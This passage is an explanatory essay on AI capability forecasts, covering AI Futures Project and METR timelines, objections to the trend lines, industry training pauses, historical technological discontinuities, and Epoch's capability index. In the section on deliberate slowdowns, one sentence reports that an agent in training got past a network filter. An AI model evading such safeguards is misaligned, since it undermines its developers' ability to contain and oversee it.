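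The third anchor is revenue. The group fits a curve from ECI scores to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, then guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure but also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expected this growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold as its median.

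With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. He says he guessed the inputs without calculating the results first. But one person guessed all of them, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes the admission that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. His colleagues ran the same model with their own inputs, added their own adjustments, and got much wider ranges:

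| August 2026 forecast for the automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the entries in the last column are forty years apart. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the group's earlier model, which put a slightly stronger coding milestone in December 2028. His own median was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better guess.

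### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described full automation of coding followed by superintelligence, all within 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year but that his median had already moved to 2028. The other co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Many readers, however, took 2027 as the group's central forecast.

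In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before full automation, it said. The press covered the change in January 2026. In the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026) gave dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributed the delay to physical limits such as power shortages and slow data-centre construction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, also puts coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

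These dates have been superseded, although the articles are still online. Even at the time, Kokotajlo's personal median for the automated coder was late 2029, earlier than the dates in the press. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, partly because METR's newer figures showed faster growth, and by August it was November 2027. The AI Futures Project has revised its 2031 forecast three times, each time to an earlier date.

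The group has also compared its scenario with actual progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff it describes would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. AI's contribution to software research was far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

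Three months later, that contribution appeared much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own share of the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The shift from furthest behind to well ahead in a single quarter could reflect explosive growth, or a disagreement between two estimates of something hard to measure.

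### The November forecasts

Before METR's estimate came out, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median was around 2030, as Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes him. To reach their shared forecast of 2027 in November, the group used several methods:

| Method | What the forecasters continued or assumed | Superhuman AI researcher |
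|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic automation levels | The changing share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | A steady rise in how much extra speed-up each point brings | July or December 2027 |
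| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone are enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7-fold AI speed-up | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The date for uplift per ECI point is December if the employees' reports are accurate, or July if AI gave no meaningful speed-up until the past year. In Davidson's model, superintelligence is about a year away, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman researcher would come sometime in 2027.

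The six methods that give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 support each other less strongly than they seem to, because much of their evidence comes from one company. Two of them use what Anthropic's employees report or how Anthropic rates its own automation, and the filtered model depends on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that assessment. If progress at Anthropic is unusual or the estimate is too high, several of the dates would shift together.

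The February date is the most fragile. To get it, the group kept its August model but used only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matched 1.7 in November 2026. Even under Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive set, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance, so the median comes from a small and extreme group of simulations. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and a filter set at a lower value would keep more ordinary simulations. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that had to match only the November figure.

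A model that gave the outcome less than a 4 percent chance is probably flawed, and filtering its output doesn't fix the flaw. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and looked for the cause in both the values they had chosen and the model's structure. They have some leading candidates but call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In December 2025, they gave later dates because they had lowered their expectations for how much AI would speed up research before full automation. That change is an obvious place to look, since METR estimates that AI now speeds up research a lot.

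Some people who broadly accept the new evidence still doubt the date. Zvi, a blogger who thought the revision went in the right direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Objections to the trend lines

METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a model works on each one alone. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar results across the messiness levels it had, which is some reassurance, but Second Thoughts points out that this can't establish what happens on tasks messier than these.

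More recently, OpenAI and Google have released data on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's research tasks. Naam calculates that the 80 percent horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR-style horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

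Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people with general programming skill, but an expert who knows the particular project may be up to ten times as fast, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

Lowering the starting point by a factor of 33 delays the date by only about 20 months, because it adds about five doublings at four months each. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, month-long tasks at 80 percent success would take 9.3 doublings and arrive in late 2029 instead of early 2028. Naam's second finding, if it holds, is therefore a stronger reason to expect a later date than his first. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short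 period for judging a growth rate, but the same caution applies to the acceleration at Anthropic.

For most of METR's series, the time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability rose together. Commenters under *METR Time Horizons* noticed that in early 2026 the 50 percent horizons had pulled ahead, while the 80 percent horizons seemed to have returned to their older, slower growth rate after a burst in 2025. Some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50 percent estimates. Soon afterwards the Mythos preview doubled the 80 percent record, which weakens the case for a slowdown, though it is only one model.

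The success rate that matters depends on the job. One commenter argues that users need a high rate when failures are serious or hard to detect. Programmers can test code and keep backups, so even a model that fails half the time can be useful to them. Such a model would be much less suited to military operations. A commander who needs 99 percent success would have to use the four-minute figure, so forecasts of when AI could run such operations can't use the same dates as forecasts of when it could write software.

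The third objection is that computing power won't grow fast enough to sustain the fast trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Companies could scale this up quickly while it took a small share of their computing budget. Once it takes a large share, they can only scale it as fast as the whole budget grows, and *METR Time Horizons* expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Continuing to scale total computing power beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may take many more years.

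This argument is good, but the slowdown was not visible by summer 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that new models were still on the fast trend, and in August the ECI was still growing at 15 points a year. Todd predicted in 2025 that all four main drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028, and he says they have so far. A slowdown also wouldn't undo past gains. By the post's own estimate, two years at the faster pace left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have, a gain that would have taken roughly two more years at the old pace.

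Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a problem that would remain even if all these trends continued. He had largely endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic, then changed his mind about what they implied. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research helps estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but it isn't evidence that such a system would soon match top experts in other fields. People with long timelines usually expect the delay at this step, because progress in other fields may need data that AI companies can't collect internally. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more research milestone.

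Tadepalli also doubts the inputs. He thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. He also doesn't believe the staff who report working up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, and by his calculation their answers imply that they work about 1.3 times as fast. This is a big problem for the labour-uplift method, which uses such self-reports without adjusting them, and a smaller one for methods that start from capability scores.

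Zvi disagrees mildly with the 2027 date and Tadepalli disagrees substantially, but neither has shown that 2027 is impossible. The trend lines support a real chance of a superhuman AI researcher that soon. They are much weaker evidence about AGI in the full sense, because that forecast depends on a step that time horizons don't measure.

### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project first stated explicitly in August 2026 that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for political delays, though some of the forecasters were assuming none. Part of the difference between an older date and a newer one may therefore come from a change in the question.

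AI companies have already slowed some of their training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic has also delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data, to January 2027.

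A two-week pause hardly matters to forecasts whose ranges cover years, but the pretraining delay could matter more. Pretraining a large model takes months, so if Anthropic starts in January, a superhuman researcher in February would have to come from a model it has already pretrained or from another company. Researchers can keep improving algorithms during the delay, though, and may recover some of the lost time when the run begins.

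Longer pauses have powerful opponents. Zvi reports that Amodei, who has argued for pacing AI development, still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this risk manageable.

A published forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be adjusted to give the overall chance of arrival. If a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 percent. The forecaster can therefore think arrival by then is less likely than not, even while considering it likely if there is no slowdown.

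Lifland and colleagues published their dates together with a call for an industry-wide pause, which makes the forecast harder to score. If companies or governments agree to a pause and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

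## How often past technologies jumped, and what became of the systems in service

AGI could arrive early without a leap, because a steady but steep trend can cross a threshold early. Evidence about leaps therefore has to come from other sources, such as the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searches that history for measures that suddenly jumped far ahead of their trends. Finding out whether those jumps made anything obsolete also requires tracing what happened to the older ships, weapons and services afterward.

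### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years. It takes a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and uses past records to calculate the average rate of progress before the advance. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the advance would have taken at that rate, minus the years that actually passed since the last record. In the paper's example, progress had been linear at two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new development reaches 800, which adds 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

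Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage instead. For an exponential trend like that,

years of progress = ln(new / old) / ln(annual growth factor)

Here "old" is the last record, "new" is the advance, and the annual growth factor is 1.1 if the trend grows 10 percent a year. Suppose a new system is three times as good as the previous best. On a trend growing 10 percent a year, the jump equals ln 3 / ln 1.1 = 11.5 years of progress. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than 10 years as a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity, so this one would count if it came soon after the last record. On a trend growing eightfold a year, the same jump equals ln 3 / ln 8 = 0.53 years of progress and wouldn't count.

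If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold a year. A ten-year discontinuity on that trend would take an improvement of 8¹⁰, or about a billionfold. Starting from the Mythos preview's 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, the next model would have to handle tasks that take a person about 1.7 million working years. So the absence of ten-year jumps in a fast AI trend means very little. A company that tripled its best horizon overnight might worry its rivals a great deal but would be only six months ahead of the trend.

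Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate can make a small improvement look large when the trend is slow. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. That is growth of 0.14 percent a year, so a 10 percent improvement would count as about 70 years of progress.

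The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that headed for infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The forecaster Nuño Sempere concedes in *Discontinuous Progress*, his own study of technological trends, that whether a point is a discontinuity "depends on which model we use". AI Impacts therefore has a researcher judge whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and calls the ones that did "robust".

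### How rare the large jumps were

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. Grace, one of the researchers, thinks further checking would change the list by at most three entries.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress | How useful it was, or what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | Taller pyramids within about a century, then no taller structure for almost 4,000 years |
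| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | Ran at a loss for years, then laid telegraph cable |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Gave lasting service |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | 227 | Small shells, and accurate enough only to hit a city |
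| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | A modified bomber made the crossing in about 16 hours |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | More than 100 | Became the world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | No clear gain in energy per dollar at first |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Cut the trip from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
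| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Other materials raised the record again within a year |

Several of these record-breakers were poor products. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Germans seem to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and its barrel needed frequent replacement.

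Some of the jumps also came from steady progress that had not yet affected the measure in question. Aircraft became faster every year after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record then reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed at once. Grace points out that somebody watching both rockets and aircraft could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way. A jump in one measure therefore need not surprise people who follow the trends that contribute to it.

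Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of trend but accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a leap in AI would probably be followed by more fast progress, and whatever the leap produced might soon be outdated too.

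Single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less certain ones, while other measures averaged 0.7. This is mild evidence against a leap in something as broad as AGI, which by definition covers most cognitive work. The two AI trends in the collection had no jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts describes the 32 percent as a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology picked at random will jump, because it chose its cases from about ninety suggestions of things that people thought might have jumped. The true chance could still be higher, since the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

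### The dispute over the base rate

To get closer to a random sample, Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, used a Wikipedia list of technologies compiled for other purposes. He read a little about each of 50 technologies and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24 percent of the sample, looked big, including aviation, printing, radar and nuclear weapons. Sempere assumed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four out of 50, or 8 percent. He rounded this to a 10 percent chance of such a jump over a technology's lifetime, or about 0.1 percent a year.

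A researcher on the AI Impacts project replied that the two percentages came from different stages of screening. Sempere had started with all kinds of technologies and counted those that looked promising after a quick read, while AI Impacts had started with promising candidates, gathered data on them, and counted those whose jumps turned out to be large and robust. Eight of his technologies were also in the AI Impacts collection. He had listed seven of them as probable big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, or a little over 40 percent. If that share holds for the rest, his 24 percent falls to about 10 percent, close to the figure he had guessed.

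The researcher suspected that even this was too high, because some of Sempere's entries, such as "robotics", cover many technologies, any one of which could have jumped, while others, such as "condoms", cover few. Sempere checked and found big jumps equally common among the broad and narrow entries. The overlap contains eight technologies, and the other 42 rest on one person's judgement, so neither estimate can be precise. But both methods suggest that large jumps are unusual but not extremely rare.

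Sempere then raised his estimate for AI to 30 percent, or about 2 percent a year if AI is a technology that jumps. He said he did this by feel, and partly because GPT-3, then new, might have been a jump. He also allowed that the base rates might apply only while humans do the research, which is a large exception because the main argument for an AGI leap is that AI will take over the research. Past technologies can supply a low starting estimate for the leap, but none of them improved itself.

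Another participant in the debate thought the exercise was almost useless. A few specialists may watch a number climb smoothly for years while the result surprises everyone else, so the better test is whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. For armed forces, this is close to asking whether their equipment became obsolete before they could replace it.

### HMS *Dreadnought* and the older battleships

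HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906, is the most famous case of a weapon supposedly making its rivals obsolete at once. In the book review *Dreadnoughts and Super-Dreadnoughts*, Calouro calls the claim a "dictum" that people interested in battleships know well. The First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online repeats it, crediting the Royal Navy and its chief, Admiral Fisher, with having "made all other battleships obsolete".

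*Dreadnought* could fire eight 12-inch guns to either side, while *Agamemnon*, one of the last British battleships of the older type, had four guns of that size and some lighter ones. *Dreadnought* was also faster, at 21 knots against 18. Its armour was about the same, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*. These were good improvements, but much smaller than the jumps in the AI Impacts list. Fisher got *Dreadnought* from first keel plate to commissioning in 14 months by using guns and turrets that manufacturers had already finished for other ships and by delaying other construction.

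Britain lost the most from the new design. Before *Dreadnought*, the Royal Navy had 25 more first-class battleships than its rivals, but in the new class it led by one, according to The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete*. The United States laid down its first two ships of the type in the month *Dreadnought* entered service and completed them in early 1910. By then even Brazil had a more powerful ship. Britain kept its lead only by building a new fleet. In 1914 it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, according to The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever*.

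The older ships still stayed in service. The Royal Navy commissioned *Agamemnon* in June 1908, eighteen months after *Dreadnought* had supposedly made it obsolete, and kept it in commission until March 1919. In 1915 the Allies sent mostly older battleships to attack the Dardanelles, partly because losing them would matter less. They lost several, including *Goliath*, a ship from 1900 that an Ottoman torpedo sank in May. Germany took six older battleships to Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the war, and lost one. Another of the six, *Schleswig-Holstein*, was 31 years old when it shelled a Polish garrison at Danzig on 1 September 1939, in the opening minutes of the Second World War.

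*Dreadnought* led the major navies to stop ordering battleships of the older design within a few years. The older ships they already owned lost their place in the front line against a modern fleet, but they could still do other work. They were still useful against a garrison that had no battleship, for example, even though better ships existed elsewhere. If obsolete means no longer worth keeping, most of the older battleships became obsolete some time between 1914 and the early 1920s, rather than when *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906.

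### The atomic bomb and conventional forces

Nuclear weapons are a much better match for the leap in the strong claim. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the 1945 jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, or more than three thousand if the earlier trend is drawn differently.

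The atomic bomb may not have brought a jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is $16,800 per ton, while TNT itself had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Including development costs, the bomb's average was $111,000 per ton. These numbers are rough, and the comparison favors TNT because it sets a finished bomb against loose explosive.

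But a military planner cares more about what each aircraft can destroy. Burning the centre of Tokyo in March 1945 took nearly 300 bombers, and five months later a single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculates in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the wartime atomic bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing, even including development costs. By 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

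There were very few atomic bombs at first. AI Impacts quotes a second-hand count of nine built by the end of the 1946 tests, five of which the United States had set off, leaving four. For 1948, one commenter on Christiano's post says fewer than 100, and another says barely a dozen, mostly unusable for lack of maintenance. Christiano puts the stockpile above 100 by 1950. None of these figures is official, but they all suggest that the arsenal took years to become large.

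The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Christiano thinks this four-year lead was probably decisive and that the United States chose not to press it. Several commenters doubt that the United States could have pressed it, because the bombs had to be carried by B-29s, which were slow beside the new jet fighters, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. Both sides are guessing about a war that didn't happen, but the commenters' doubts rest on more than hindsight, because part of their case was tested soon afterwards.

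In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South. The United States had a hundred or more atomic bombs, and neither North Korea nor China, which entered the war that autumn, had any. American troops still fought for three years with rifles, artillery and tanks, and B-29s dropped ordinary bombs. After Soviet-built jets shot down several B-29s in October 1951, the Air Force switched them to night raids. More than 30,000 American troops died before the armistice of July 1953, which left the front near the old border.

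The Korean War shows that a country with a superior weapon still needs other forces for when it doesn't use that weapon. The war began five years after the first atomic bombs, the largest military jump on record, and an army without infantry and artillery would have lost South Korea. American leaders decided against using nuclear weapons because they feared a wider war with the Soviet Union and wanted to keep the bombs for it, so the war isn't evidence that the weapons would have failed in Korea.

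One commenter rejects the whole comparison with AI because bombs have to be manufactured. The United States couldn't mass-produce them until after 1950, whereas a company can copy a finished program immediately. The objection is strong where the program itself does the damage, as in Mitre's example of a cyber strike, but weaker for anything that also needs missiles, ships or trained crews.

Bombers also stayed in service after the next jump. The missile that the Soviet Union tested in August 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend in speed, yet the American B-52, in service since 1955, is still flying. Missiles can do the bomber's most urgent job far faster, but nobody can recall one or send it to look for a target.

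### Carriers and battleships

Aircraft carriers displaced battleships without any comparable jump. Britain completed *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, and for the next two decades most admirals regarded aircraft mainly as scouts for the battle fleet. Aircraft improved steadily in the meantime. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956, long after carriers had displaced battleships.

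Proof that aircraft could defeat battleships accumulated in less than two years. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. Aircraft from Japanese carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and three days later Japanese aircraft from land bases sank two large British warships at sea. At Midway in June 1942, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers and decided the battle without help from battleships. The National Interest describes big-gun ships as "the Queen of the Seas" until the end of the war, which is defensible for the Atlantic but hard to reconcile with the Pacific after Midway.

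Taranto and Midway were only 19 months apart, less time than it took to build a battleship. Japan commissioned *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in the same month as Pearl Harbor, and American carrier aircraft sank it in April 1945. For a navy that had ignored aircraft until 1940, the change was sudden, even though the underlying trend had been smooth for more than twenty years. This is the best historical support for the fear behind the strong claim, although it involved no leap in technology.

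Even so, navies used the surviving battleships for other work. The United States repaired six of the eight hit at Pearl Harbor and used them mostly to shell islands before landings. *Missouri*, completed in 1944, bombarded the Korean coast in the 1950s, fired missiles at Iraq in 1991 and retired in 1992, 50 years after Midway.

Ocean liners also lasted a long time, despite a very large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was centuries ahead of the trend in speed, but the aircraft carried only two men and crash-landed in an Irish bog. Ships carried more people across the Atlantic than airlines did until the late 1950s. In the forty years between, shipping companies ordered, ran and retired generations of liners. The *Queen Mary* entered service 17 years after the flight and carried passengers for three decades.

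## Whether AI capabilities have advanced in jumps so far

The argument about jumps in AI began with the size of models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better, and called such abilities emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise, which was worrying because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

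### Jumps in the score and jumps in the ability

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced the apparent jumps. On a multiplication test that credits only perfect answers, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how far each was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth improvement. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

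The same thing happens with long tasks. If a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The error rate per step falls tenfold from each row to the next. If each drop took a year, progress per step would be regular, but tests of the whole task would show a useless system, then one that works a third of the time, then a fairly dependable one. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Real systems correct some of their mistakes, so they can complete the same task with less reliability per step.

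The jump in usefulness to a buyer is real, so "mirage" is too strong a word for it. A drone that gets 99 steps right and flies into a hill on the hundredth is still lost. But anyone who measured performance on the individual steps could have seen the jump coming, so it is a poor example of the kind of leap that catches an armed force or a hospital unprepared.

Later work supports part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, scores rose above chance only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which made the jump appear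 earlier. They used this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This gives useful but limited warning, because a new generation of models can use much more than four times the computing power of the last.

All of these studies compare models without regard to when they were released. A jump in capability between two model sizes happens suddenly in the world only if a company moves quickly from one size to the other, so testing for a sudden leap requires data with dates.

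### The record since 2023

The best public record of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which stays useful longer than single benchmarks, which tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI explains that the index rates a model as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark as harder if capable models do badly on it.

The biggest break in the record came in the second half of 2024. In the edition that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, the best score was 130.0 in June 2024, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 142.7 in December, from OpenAI's o1. Before April 2024 the frontier had improved by about 8 points a year, as Epoch AI calculated. At that rate, the rise was worth

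(142.7 − 130.0) / 8 = 1.6 years of progress.

It took half a year, so o1 was roughly one year ahead of the earlier trend.

The rise came in two steps of more than 6 points each. OpenAI's o1-mini took the record to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it again three months later. As of summer 2026, no other model since GPT-4 had beaten the previous record by much more than 3 points. o1-mini and o1 were among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

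The apparent size of the jump depends on the earlier rate of progress, which is poorly known. GPT-4's score could be anywhere from about 121 to 130, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023. In its newer analysis, non-reasoning models improve by only 6 points a year, which would put o1 about 19 months ahead of trend. Alternatively, the faster trend may have begun before June. Epoch AI earlier fitted the scores with a trend that bends once, in April 2024, and then rises by about 15 points a year. Against that trend, o1 was only about four months early.

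Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. For three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models' line started higher and was two to three times as steep. In the September edition, it started 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

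Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted the individual measures nearly as well, so the acceleration may have been gradual rather than sudden. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch thinks companies may not have trained their models to work under these restrictions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. These measures don't show whether AI made an equal jump in negotiation or nursing.

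The best-documented jump in general AI ability put the frontier four to nineteen months ahead of its earlier trend, depending on the estimate. That would have mattered a great deal to a rival AI company, but it was hardly enough time for a navy to place an order.

### Whether 2026 departs from the faster trend

Since September 2024, the frontier has risen along a nearly straight line at about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the line. No model beat it in the next two months, so by mid-August the frontier was about 2 points below the line. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) scores it at 167, close to the 165.3 that the line predicted for that date, with a 90 percent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch had fitted the line only to models released by June.

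In the spring, Anthropic seemed as though it might be pulling ahead. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders' estimates for the Mythos preview put it on trend on Epoch's index, but that on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version contains more programming and long tasks. A commenter replied that the two results were never independent, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores into Epoch's.

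Todd suggested four explanations for the gain. It might be a fluke, an unusually large training run, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, or AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He favoured the first two. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much bigger model, and a company can't make every model five times as big as the last. Todd said that if Mythos was that far ahead, its 80 percent time horizon should be around 6 hours, but METR later measured it at 3.1 hours.

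METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled relies partly on Anthropic's version of the index and on unreleased models, according to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment. No one can check the estimate against Epoch's public record until those models are released.

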